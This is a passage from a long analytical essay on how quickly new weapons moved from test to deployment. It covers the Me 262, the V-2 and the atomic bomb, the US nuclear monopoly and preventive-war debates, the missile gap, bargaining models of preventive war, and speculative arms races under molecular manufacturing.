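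Germany was short of chromium and nickel, which HistoryNet describes as a weakness of the Jumo 004 engine throughout its life. Engineers had to use less of both metals in parts that ran extremely hot, and a production engine often lasted only 10 to 25 hours. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet*, large-scale production did not start until late 1944, though factories then made more than 5,000 engines by May 1945. Hitler's demand for a bomber version also caused some delay, but there would have been few fighters anyway without engines.

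Perhaps 300 of the about 1,430 Me 262s built saw combat. Allied bombing had cut the fuel supply, experienced pilots were scarce, and Allied fighters waited near the airfields to attack jets as they took off or landed. Building aircraft faster would have done little to solve these problems.

Britain's jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, first flew in March 1943, nearly eight months after the Me 262, yet both went into action in the summer of 1944. The Meteor was slower and the two never met in combat, so they were not quite equivalent. Still, Germany had lost almost all of its testing lead before it had a jet squadron ready to fight.

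The V-2 took almost as long. The first successful rocket flew from Peenemünde on 3 October 1942, and the first to hit London landed on 8 September 1944. In between, Germany moved production into tunnels to protect it from bombing. Concentration camp prisoners built the rockets, and more prisoners died than people were killed in V-2 attacks. Engineers made thousands of changes to the missile, which kept breaking up on its way down, and starting production early did not help much while the design was still changing.

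Nobody could shoot down a V-2, and no other country had anything like it, so by these measures Germany had a lead of years. But each rocket carried only about a ton of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Germany fired just over 3,000 in almost seven months, mostly at London and Antwerp. By comparison, the RAF had dropped about 2,300 tons of bombs in the first Window raid on Hamburg.

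### The atomic bomb

No other major weapon of the war went from test to use as quickly as the atomic bomb. The United States exploded a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. It dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima 21 days later and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days after that.

The Hiroshima bomb did not depend on the New Mexico test. It fired one piece of uranium into another along a gun barrel, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered this design so reliable that he planned to use it without a full-scale trial. In April he had written in the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the first bomb should be ready about 1 August. The cruiser Indianapolis left San Francisco with the gun and some of the uranium a few hours after the test. The bomb was ready on time, and bad weather caused most of the remaining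 delay before it was used.

Plutonium would start reacting too early in a gun, so the other bomb used explosives to squeeze a plutonium sphere from all sides. This design was much harder to get right and did need a test. Groves had estimated its force at 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, but it was more than 20,000.

By then the slow work of building the plants was done. Groves took charge of the project in September 1942. Construction of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began in February 1943, and work on the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, followed later that year. The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, and its plutonium began to reach Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, in February 1945. Hanford had to be built first because even the test bomb needed its plutonium. The project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

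The Army meanwhile prepared the aircraft and crews. It began modifying B-29 bombers late in 1943 and started dropping dummy bombs in March 1944, before anyone had enough plutonium or uranium for a real one. The unit that would carry the bombs, the 509th Composite Group, formed in December 1944 and moved to Tinian, a Pacific island within range of Japan, in the early summer of 1945. From 20 July its crews practised over Japan with bombs shaped like the plutonium weapon but filled with ordinary explosives. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the group as ready when the order came on 25 July to attack as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed. The three weeks between Trinity and Hiroshima made up 2% of the nearly 35 months since Groves's appointment.

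Building an atomic arsenal would take months after the first bomb. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, a memorandum that Dannen transcribed, Groves expected three or four bombs in September and the same in October, at least five in November and seven in December. With the first three in August, that would have made at least 21 by the end of the year. Running the reactors faster produced more of an unwanted plutonium isotope, which could make a bomb go off early and weaken the blast. Groves could also get slightly more bombs by combining uranium and plutonium in one design. He estimated that switching would lose ten days of production, which the plants would make up in about a month, but he preferred to wait until he had seen what the existing bombs did.

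On 10 August Groves (1945) told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that the next plutonium bomb would be ready for use after 17 or 18 August, instead of 24 August. Manufacturing improvements had saved four days. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, from The President and the Bomb, reproduces Marshall's answer that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. President Truman stopped the atomic attacks the same day. Until then, production had largely set their pace, because the order of 25 July allowed the Air Force to use further bombs as they became available. After Japan surrendered, bomb production fell well below the wartime schedule.

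### What a few weeks could change

Window's head start mattered most in the raids on Hamburg. They killed between 35,000 and 40,000 people, most in a firestorm on the second night, while the German defences were still confused. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, warned Hitler that six more such attacks could stop arms production. Bomber Command could not repeat it that often. Berlin was larger, farther away and harder to burn, and the German defences had recovered before the main attacks on it began in November. German arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944.

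These cases give some support to the claim that deployment can take weeks. Window needed no new aircraft and very little training, so the whole force could use it on the first night. Knickebein spread quickly for a similar reason. But if such a weapon is also easy to understand, the enemy can also respond in weeks. The proximity fuze was an exception. Existing guns could fire it, but an enemy would have had to mass-produce the valves to copy it.

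Instant manufacturing would have removed much less of the delay elsewhere. It would have helped the proximity fuze in its first year, but the Allies then withheld the fuze from their own armies for longer than it had taken to go from test to combat. German engineers would still have had to stop the V-2 from breaking up, and the Me 262 needed pilots and fuel as well as better engines. Wartime governments could settle contract disputes quickly, but they could not end a nickel shortage by decree.

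The atomic bomb may have changed how the war ended, but it is not evidence about short leads, because Germany had surrendered in May 1945 without building a working reactor and the Soviet bomb was four years away. A government that waited for a nuclear test before taking the American project seriously would have had three weeks to react before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had known about the project for years from its spies.

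Historians still disagree about how much the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, partly because the Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, between the two attacks. The National Security Archive has collected documents relevant to this question and to whether Truman needed the bomb to avoid an invasion. A month's delay would have moved the Hiroshima attack to early September, still well before the landing planned for 1 November but after four weeks of Soviet advances in Manchuria. Historians also disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered before then.

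## 1945–1962: The American nuclear monopoly and the case for preventive war

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, from the Trinity test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Britain's lead in dreadnoughts had lasted 34 months, and Germany had older battleships to set against them, whereas the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to an atomic bomb. If a long lead in a powerful weapon is enough to give a country a decisive advantage, the United States should have had that advantage in these years.

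### Bombs in pieces

| Year | US bombs, official count | US bombs, independent estimate | Soviet bombs, estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1,436 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 3,057 | 200 |

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The higher estimates come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same American figures as CNDP for 1945 to 1950. The estimates for 1947 and 1948 are more than twice the official counts, but both sets of figures show a very small stock in the first three years.

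During the war, Groves had scheduled at least 21 bombs for completion by the end of 1945. After Japan surrendered, many scientists left Los Alamos for universities. In March 1946 the managers at Hanford shut down the oldest of their three reactors to preserve it, because radiation was making its graphite swell. Output recovered after Pacific tests in spring 1948 confirmed designs that yielded more bombs from the same material. In 1949 factories began producing the Mark 4, the first atomic bomb designed for mass production.

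Very few people knew how small the stock was. Truman does not seem to have received a formal count until April 1947. Senator Brien McMahon, who largely wrote the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer.

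The military also stored most of the bombs in pieces, because the batteries and the plutonium core could stay inside an assembled bomb only for days. A team of about 40 people needed two to three days to assemble one bomb, and in June 1948 there were three teams. Working without a break, they would have needed five to seven weeks to assemble 50 bombs. That spring, as the Soviet Union began to obstruct traffic to Berlin, all the qualified teams were in the Pacific for the bomb tests.

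Bombers were just as scarce. Through most of 1948 the Air Force had about 30 B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. They would have had to collect the bombs from another base and then fly to bases overseas, because a B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return. The B-29s that Truman sent to Britain in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, could not carry atomic bombs, although the press assumed they could. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his whole force to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

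By the middle of 1950 the command had about 250 suitable bombers and 18 assembly teams. The United States had therefore taken about five years to get from a successful test to a force that might have been able to carry out its war plan, and it had lost its nuclear monopoly the year before.

### What an atomic attack would have done

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how much an atomic attack would hurt the Soviet war effort. Six officers, two from each service, answered in May 1949. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), examined the opening phase of the then-current war plan, which called for atomic attacks on 70 cities in about 30 days. Other planning papers set the number of bombs at 133.

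Harmon and colleagues estimated that the attacks would kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would quickly run short. But the damage to industry would not be permanent. The attacks alone would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor seriously weaken its control. The bombing would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight.

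The report also concluded that the attacks would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages of fuel and equipment would slow it down later. The officers used an intelligence estimate that allowed for the Soviet army overrunning most of Western Europe in roughly the first 90 days.

The estimate assumed that every bomb reached its target, because the Joint Chiefs had told the committee to leave the chances of delivery to a separate study. This assumption favored the attacker, and the Dayton exercise suggests that it did so heavily. The officers still wanted to use the bomb early in any war with the Soviet Union, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. They thought it would be valuable once a war had begun but could not win one alone, which is well short of a decisive advantage.

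The monopoly did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Berlin blockade that June. It may have discouraged Stalin from going further, for example by shooting down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, but he had other reasons to avoid a war. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, which had ended only three years earlier.

### The arguments for attacking first

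According to Gentile, a military historian, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States after 1945, but leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal. Groves was more direct, writing in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm and trusted ally before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West, while it alone had the bomb, should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.

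Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department promptly disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants within a week if ordered to.

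Advocates of preventive war generally believed that war with the Soviet Union was likely sooner or later, that the Soviet government would not honour an agreement to do without the bomb, and that war would be far worse once both sides had it. If all three were true, it would be better to fight early. The last two beliefs were fairly plausible in 1950, but the expectation of war was a guess that turned out to be wrong.

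Truman answered in a radio address on 1 September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators and not of democracies. NSC-68, a policy paper his officials had finished in April, also gave moral reasons against it, along with a military argument much like Harmon's. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviet leaders to give in and that their army could still take most of Europe and Asia, in which case the United States would lose the allies the war was meant to protect.

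The question of preventive war came up again under Eisenhower. In September 1953 he wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to start a war deliberately before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected on principle. Eisenhower told reporters that August that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and his official policy at the end of the year ruled one out.

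The loudest demands for preventive war came after the monopoly was over. The Soviet test had ended the American lead in testing, but by the estimates above, the United States still had at least 299 bombs in 1950 against about five Soviet ones, and it finally had the aircraft to use them. The best military opportunity, such as it was, therefore came several years after Trinity and lasted into the early 1950s. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, dates Soviet aircraft that could bomb America to 1954.

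### A shorter lead with the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Truman ordered work on it to continue on 31 January 1950, against the advice of a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would get one first. Soviet physicists had been working on fusion weapons since at least 1948.

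How long the American lead lasted depends on what counts as an equivalent.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Who led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First large explosion using fusion | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | US by 9 months |
| First test of a two-stage bomb | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | US by almost 37 months |
| First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union by 6 months |

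The American device of 1952 exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, but it weighed some 80 tons and needed a refrigeration plant, so it was not a usable weapon. The Soviet device of 1953 was small enough for an aircraft, but it used a simpler design and was about one twenty-fifth as powerful. Both countries eventually adopted two-stage bombs, in which an atomic explosion compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. This design does not limit a bomb's power the way the simpler one did.

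The United States put a few emergency hydrogen bombs into service in 1954, two years before it dropped a two-stage bomb in a test. As hydrogen bombs entered service, the stockpile's total explosive power rose from 73 megatons in 1953 to 339 in 1954, 2,880 in 1955 and 9,189 in 1956, according to the Department of Energy. Most of the build-up therefore came after the Soviet test of 1953, and a large part of it came after the 1955 test. Even so, the American advantage in bombs and bombers stayed very large, because the Soviet Union also had to build up a force.

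### The missile gap

The Soviet Union flew the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), over a long range on 21 August 1957, and used a version of it to launch the satellite Sputnik in October. The American Atlas first flew its full range in November 1958, so the Soviet lead in testing was about 15 months. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

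In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs ready in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. Some newspaper columnists expected far more. These forecasts raised fears that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 election campaign.

In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four ICBMs ready to fire from its main operational base. Its R-7 missile was enormous, took many hours to prepare and needed liquid oxygen that crews could not leave in its tanks. Each launch site was so large and expensive that Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better missile. Although the Soviet Union had been 15 months ahead in testing, the first American Atlas crews went on alert in California in the autumn of 1959, a little before the first R-7s became operational.

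Missiles were a minor part of both arsenals. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, by the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), lists six American warheads on ICBMs in 1959 and 7,000 on bombers. For 1960, CNDP gives a total of 20,434 American warheads and 1,605 Soviet ones.

American U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The first successful spy satellite returned film that August. By September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers, which was still too high. Kennedy nevertheless continued a large build-up, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Mistaken fear of a Soviet lead thus helped widen the American lead. In October 1962 the United States had well over 100 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had at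 most a few dozen. Historians generally count the Soviet disadvantage among Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than at any other time.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Wohlstetter (1958) complained that the shock of Sputnik had almost worn off after only a slight increase in bomber and missile production. Wohlstetter (1974) later argued that the missile gap was a brief exception and that, in the years afterwards, American officials tended to underestimate future Soviet missile and bomber forces. If he was right, the missile gap is weak evidence that fears of a rival's lead are usually exaggerated.

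### Huntington on the opening phase

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, argued that "the danger of war is highest in the opening phases of an arms race", when the challenger has announced that it wants parity or superiority and nobody knows how the other state will respond. The other state may keep the peace by looking for allies or building more weapons of its own. It can also attack before it loses its advantage. Or it can do nothing at first and then rearm in a panic, as Huntington thought Britain and France did in the 1930s. The challenger then sees this panicked rearmament as preparation for war and may fight while it is still ahead.

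If the two states get through this stage, each learns what to expect from the other. Increases become routine, and the balance settles somewhere between the old ratio and the one the challenger wanted. Huntington listed 13 races since 1840. In a 1987 reprint, the editors calculated that the five that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, the three that ended in arms control about 10, and those that petered out about 20.

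This is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the five races that ended in war, four ended in the Second World War and one in the First, so the list contains only two wars. If a race usually takes a decade or two to end peacefully, the races that end in war will be shorter on average even if the risk of war is the same every year. Huntington also counts the Anglo-German naval race as ending peacefully in 1912, although the two countries went to war two years later. The most dangerous crisis of the Soviet-American race came in 1962, about 16 years after the race began by his dating.

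Later theorists also questioned whether a long arms race becomes safe. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a model in which some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races lead to war. In their model, an arms race can lead to peace because both sides eventually have enough weapons to deter an attack. *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticises their assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and develops alternative models, most of which suggest that an arms race is unlikely to produce a stable peace.

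Huntington worried less about races in new technology than about races in numbers. He compared technological races to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. A state that fell behind in one weapon could catch up in the next, so rapid innovation tended to make rivals equal. He regarded the American monopoly as a rare exception, because the United States already had the bomb from the previous war when the new rivalry began. He considered the hydrogen bomb more typical, because by his count the Soviet Union was only ten months behind the United States.

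Part of his reasoning depended on slow production. If a weapon takes several years to go from design to use in quantity, news of it leaks out and the second state can start its own programme before the first can exploit its lead. If production took weeks, that protection would largely disappear. It would also be hard to reconcile his two main claims, that rapid innovation means arms races are always beginning and that their beginnings are the most dangerous time. He expected equality between the rivals to prevent war, but with production that fast they might not have time to become equal.

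### Why a fast shift is harder to bargain over

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that two states might fight a preventive war, even though both would be better off with a deal that avoided the damage, because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger. Later work on his model gives a simple condition for when this leads to war.

States 1 and 2 divide a territory whose benefits are worth 1 in each period. State 1 is rising, and state 2 makes an offer in each period that state 1 can accept or answer with war. The model uses these symbols:

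- p is the probability that state 1 would win a war now.
- Δ is the increase in that probability in the next period, after which it stays constant.
- d is the fraction of the territory's value that a war would destroy.
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next period.
- x* is the share that state 2 will have to offer once state 1 is stronger, and equals (p + Δ)(1 − d).

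The winner of a war gets everything that survives it, for ever. State 2 attacks in the first period if

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(1 − x*)/(1 − δ).

The left side is what state 2 expects from fighting now. The right side is the best it can hope for from peace: the whole territory for one period, and then whatever state 1 leaves it. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, so that δ is close to 1, the condition becomes

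Δ(1 − d) > d.

In other words, state 2 attacks if it would lose more by waiting than the war would destroy. Since the shift Δ cannot exceed 1, it is never large enough to meet this condition when war would destroy half or more of what is at stake. This fits Eisenhower's refusal to start a preventive war reasonably well, since such a war would have been more destructive as the Soviet arsenal grew.

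Suppose, using invented numbers, that each period is a year and δ is 0.9, so holding the whole territory forever is worth 10. War would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. State 1 has a 20% chance of winning now and will eventually have a 60% chance.

| How the 40-point shift arrives | State 2's value from war now | State 2's best value from peace | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once, after one year | 6.4 | 5.7 | War |
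| Eight equal steps, a year apart | 6.4 | 7.9 | Peace |
| Eight equal steps, a month apart | 6.4 | 5.5 | War |

When the shift takes eight years, state 2 can keep the whole territory for the first six, then offer 4% in the seventh year, 8% in the eighth and 48% from then on. State 1 accepts because it would gain less by fighting while it is weak than by waiting. When the shift takes one year, state 1 can give up only one year's benefits before it grows strong, which is too little to make up for state 2's later losses, and although state 1 would promise more, nobody could enforce the promise.

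The monthly row shows that small steps can still lead to war if they come quickly. Each step is only five points, far too small to pass the single-period test, but all eight take less than a year. With these numbers, an even shift leads to war if it takes less than about 2.7 years. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, proved more generally that persistent shifts can cause war even when each is relatively small, and that the war may come only after a delay.

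Rapid deployment matters in the theory because it leaves the rising state less time to compensate its rival. A shift of the same size over a decade, such as a slow naval build-up, gives diplomats much more time to negotiate that compensation.

### Seeing the programme in time

Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that the threat of attack might also deter a rising state from arming. If a military programme takes time to yield results and everyone can see it, the state will not start it, and no war happens. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the rising state is doing. That state may try to arm in secret, and its rival may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro apply this second possibility to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

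The Soviet programme was hard to observe. Groves had thought the Soviet Union would need up to 20 years to build a bomb. On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, but on 20 September the CIA still estimated that a Soviet bomb was possible by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probable by mid-1953. Truman announced the test three days later. Even a president who wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb would have thought he still had at least nine months, and planners did not reliably know where all the programme's plants were.

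The threat of attack can deter a weapons programme only if the other side can detect the programme, decide what to do and strike before it is complete. The Soviet bomb took four years of intensive work after August 1945, and even that did not give the United States enough warning. If the same work took four weeks, a cautious government would probably learn of it only afterwards, while a nervous one might attack on much thinner evidence. Faster deployment makes both mistakes easier to make, though the theory does not predict which is more likely.

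### Rebuilding within weeks

Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to nuclear disarmament. Several former American officials, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, had called for a world without nuclear weapons. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, objected that nobody had shown such a world would be safer. He argued that states would still have the knowledge, the specialists and probably some hidden plutonium, since enough for a bomb would fit in his freezer. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but he thought a country like India, which had already built some, might need "a few weeks, or less".

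Every former nuclear power would therefore keep plans to rebuild at short notice and lists of the sites where its rivals could rebuild. In a serious crisis, each would assume that the others had begun. The first to finish might attack its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to unless they let in inspectors. "It would be a nervous world," Schelling concluded. Bargaining theory raises the same worry. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a first-strike advantage works like a large and rapid shift in power, because a state that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent.

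One reply is that equal readiness to rebuild could itself deter, because a state gains little by rearming if it knows its rival will do the same at once. Schelling raised this possibility himself, and suggested that rivals in a crisis might even agree to rebuild small arsenals under inspection. A Hudson Institute paper considers the idea worth examining as a way to deter states from breaking out of a disarmament treaty. A Brookings paper (2012), sceptical of abolition but not opposed to it, recommends that any treaty include clear rules for how major powers could rearm after a violation. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, answers Schelling directly and treats the difficulty of verification as separate from his main argument. The two are connected, however, because a state that cannot trust the inspectors has more reason to start rebuilding early.

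Whether readiness would deter depends mainly on how well the means of rebuilding could survive an attack. Suppose two states can each finish a first bomb in four weeks and then build one a week, roughly the rate Groves planned for the autumn of 1945. If one starts a week before the other, it will have the only bomb for a week. That bomb could be decisive against a rival with one plant, but if the rival had ten scattered sites, it would destroy only one and invite retaliation soon afterwards.

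Scattering and hiding the sites would therefore make a rebuilding race less dangerous, but inspectors have to know where the sites are. Schelling pointed out the same problem with proposals to store warheads under inspection, away from their missiles, because the inspected locations could not stay secret from an attacker. States could instead put declared sites deep underground, but they would then have something close to the protected arsenals that disarmament was meant to replace.

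## 1986–2017: Molecular manufacturing and the argument for deployment within weeks

Schelling worried about a race to rebuild one kind of weapon that a few countries already knew how to make. From the mid-1980s, a small group of engineers and writers described a technology that, if it worked, would let a state build almost any weapon quickly. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, introduced it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He first called it nanotechnology, but switched to "molecular manufacturing" when other scientists began using the earlier term for unrelated work.

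*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review for the American charitable funder Open Philanthropy, describes the mature form that Drexler had in mind. A "nanofactory", perhaps the size of a desktop machine, would take in simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Tiny devices inside would hold reactive molecules and push them together in a fixed order, so that each bonded exactly where the design required. Bigger devices would then join the resulting pieces into larger ones. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* outlines Drexler's 1992 version, which had ten such stages and would make an object of about a kilogram in roughly an hour.

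Drexler expected these factories to be fast because small parts travel shorter distances. He reasoned that an arm a million times smaller could make a million times as many movements per second, and that a factory full of such arms would produce a million times as much for its weight.

He also expected them to need no retooling. A car plant needs new dies and fixtures for each new model, but a nanofactory, like a 3D printer, would need only a new data file. The same machine would make the prototype and all later copies by the same process, so redesigning a weapon for production and equipping a plant to make it would add little to the deployment lag. Testing would also be faster, because engineers could make a changed part on the spot and try it immediately.

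A nanofactory could build another nanofactory. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a microscopic replicator of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second and so copied itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. It would make 36 copies in ten hours working alone, but there would be about 69 billion replicators if every copy also made copies. *Nanosystems* gave a longer doubling time for whole production systems, at just under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours.

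*First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, an enthusiast's essay by Anissimov, applied the idea to a tabletop machine that weighs 10 kilograms and takes 15 hours to copy itself. One machine would become 200 million after 28 rounds of copying, which takes about 18 days. Anissimov allowed another week to deliver them to homes, so distribution accounts for more than a quarter of the total time. He also expected early machines to spread much more slowly because they would need a lot of power and very pure materials.

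### From a strong economy to an arms race

Discussions of molecular manufacturing included the idea of a decisive lead almost from the start. According to the writer Ed Regis, whom Anissimov quotes, Drexler reasoned that the first nation to develop the technology would become the world's dominant power, and he wanted that nation to be a democracy.

Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with two colleagues, imagines how this might go wrong. Japan builds the first machine that can position molecules and keeps the details secret. A French laboratory soon succeeds by a different method, and the United States follows a year later with military funding. None of the three is especially hostile, but their strategists keep finding ways for the leader to disarm everyone else safely, while defences "seem possible in principle, but not in time". The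 story ends with the race between negotiators and weapons designers still close.

The 1991 story shows governments becoming frightened but does not explain why being slightly behind would be so dangerous. Gubrud explained this six years later in *Nanotechnology and International Security*.

### What each lost doubling costs

Gubrud assumed two hostile states with roughly equal technology and resources. Each would first let its basic machines copy themselves, perhaps every fifteen minutes, until they ran out of material or energy. Those machines would build more specialised ones, which would make the weapons. He estimated that the whole build-up would take a day with mature technology, but expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities.

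Under these conditions, a state that starts one round of copying late has half as many machines as its rival, and it stays at half for as long as both keep doubling. Suppose both sides begin with a stock F, both double it in time T, and the leader starts a time L before the follower. At time t after the leader's start, the leader has F × 2^(t/T) and the follower has F × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

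force ratio = 2^(L/T).

The ratio is 2 raised to an exponent equal to the lead divided by the doubling time. Because t cancels out, the ratio does not shrink as the build-up continues. This is the main difference from the even build-up discussed earlier, in which a follower one month behind had almost caught up in relative terms after a year.

| Doubling time | Force ratio from a 30-day lead |
| --- | --- |
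| 1 year | 1.06 |
| 4 months | 1.19 |
| 1 month | 2 |
| 15 days | 4 |
| 1 week | About 20 |
| 1 day | About 1.1 billion |

American output of proximity fuzes, a small product with the highest priority, doubled about every four months during the Second World War. At that rate, a state with a month's lead would produce about 19% more than its rival. Gubrud thought that an imbalance of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. A month's lead would produce a four-to-one imbalance only if the state doubled its production base every 15 days and its rival started a full month later.

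Strictly, the formula applies only to factories, and a factory makes no weapons while it is copying itself. If a one-tonne factory can make its own weight in a day, ten days of copying produce 1,024 tonnes of factories and no weapons. If the owner switches them all to weapons for the tenth day, there are 512 tonnes of factories and 512 tonnes of weapons. Switching a day earlier produces the same tonnage of weapons but half as many factories, and switching before that produces less of both. Both sides would therefore do best to make weapons only in the last day or two, and a rival that counted only finished weapons would get almost no warning. The Admiralty had a milder version of this problem in 1909, when it feared that Germany was storing gun mountings before laying any keels.

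### Starting first, and in secret

Once both states have the technology, the lead that matters changes from the gap between their first tests to the time one side needs to notice that the other has begun building, decide what to do, and start its own build-up. Gubrud wrote that a state in this position could not risk losing any time. Each state would know the other was thinking the same way, so both would be tempted to begin before there was any evidence of a threat.

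He expected the temptation to be strongest for the side that thought itself slightly weaker. That side might have less territory, or factories that copied themselves more slowly, and starting early and in secret would be its best way to make up for that.

The danger depends on how quickly a rival would find out. In 1949, 25 days passed between the first Soviet atomic test and Truman's announcement. If a secret build-up doubled every week and went unanswered for 25 days, the side that began it would lead by about twelve to one. If inspectors noticed within a day and their government took two more days to respond, the lead would be only 1.35 to one. With doubling every day, the same three-day delay would produce a lead of eight to one. Inspection would therefore help a great deal against weekly doubling, but much less against daily doubling.

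Gubrud did favour inspection. He acknowledged that a ban on making weapons with such machines is easy to dismiss as impractical and unverifiable, but he thought governments could do a great deal if they had the will. In his view, the greatest threat was the sheer quantity of weapons, and states could let foreign monitors check that nobody was mass-producing them or preparing plants to do so. He wanted these arrangements in place before any confrontation, because he expected a weak inspection system to collapse in a serious crisis. Treder was less hopeful about monitoring, and thought it would be nearly impossible to know how much military capacity a neighbour might soon have, since engineers could perfect new weapons quickly and factories could then mass-produce them at once.

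### From building to striking

A state that secretly gains an early lead will lose it once its rivals find out. Gubrud thought the state might then feel compelled to attack while it was still ahead. This is the bargaining problem behind preventive war, with the shift in power happening within days.

Even two states that stayed equally armed might not be safe. Gubrud expected both to fill the oceans and near-Earth space with small armed machines, since nobody owns those places. The two forces would mingle, and the more machines there were, the closer each would be to its nearest enemy. An attacker could order all its machines to fire at the same moment, while the victim's machines could warn one another no faster than light, and in practice somewhat more slowly. As the distances shrank, the victim would have less time to respond and the advantage of firing first would grow. By the definitions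 used here, the build-up would lack arms race stability and the resulting standoff would lack crisis stability.

Gubrud doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to disarm the rest, because he expected the "more or less simultaneous emergence" of molecular manufacturing among the leading powers. He thought that getting it a few years early would be extremely expensive, that the industry would probably grow up in several countries at once, and that countries that were behind would hurry to catch up.

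This is less reassuring than it sounds, because by his own arithmetic a small gap in timing becomes a large gap in production. If production doubled every week, a three-month lead, which would ordinarily count as a tie, would be worth about 13 doublings, or a ratio of roughly 8,000 to one. The ratio would stay under two to one only if the two countries started within a week of each other. His doubt is much stronger if the early machines double slowly, or if something other than numbers prevents the leader from attacking.

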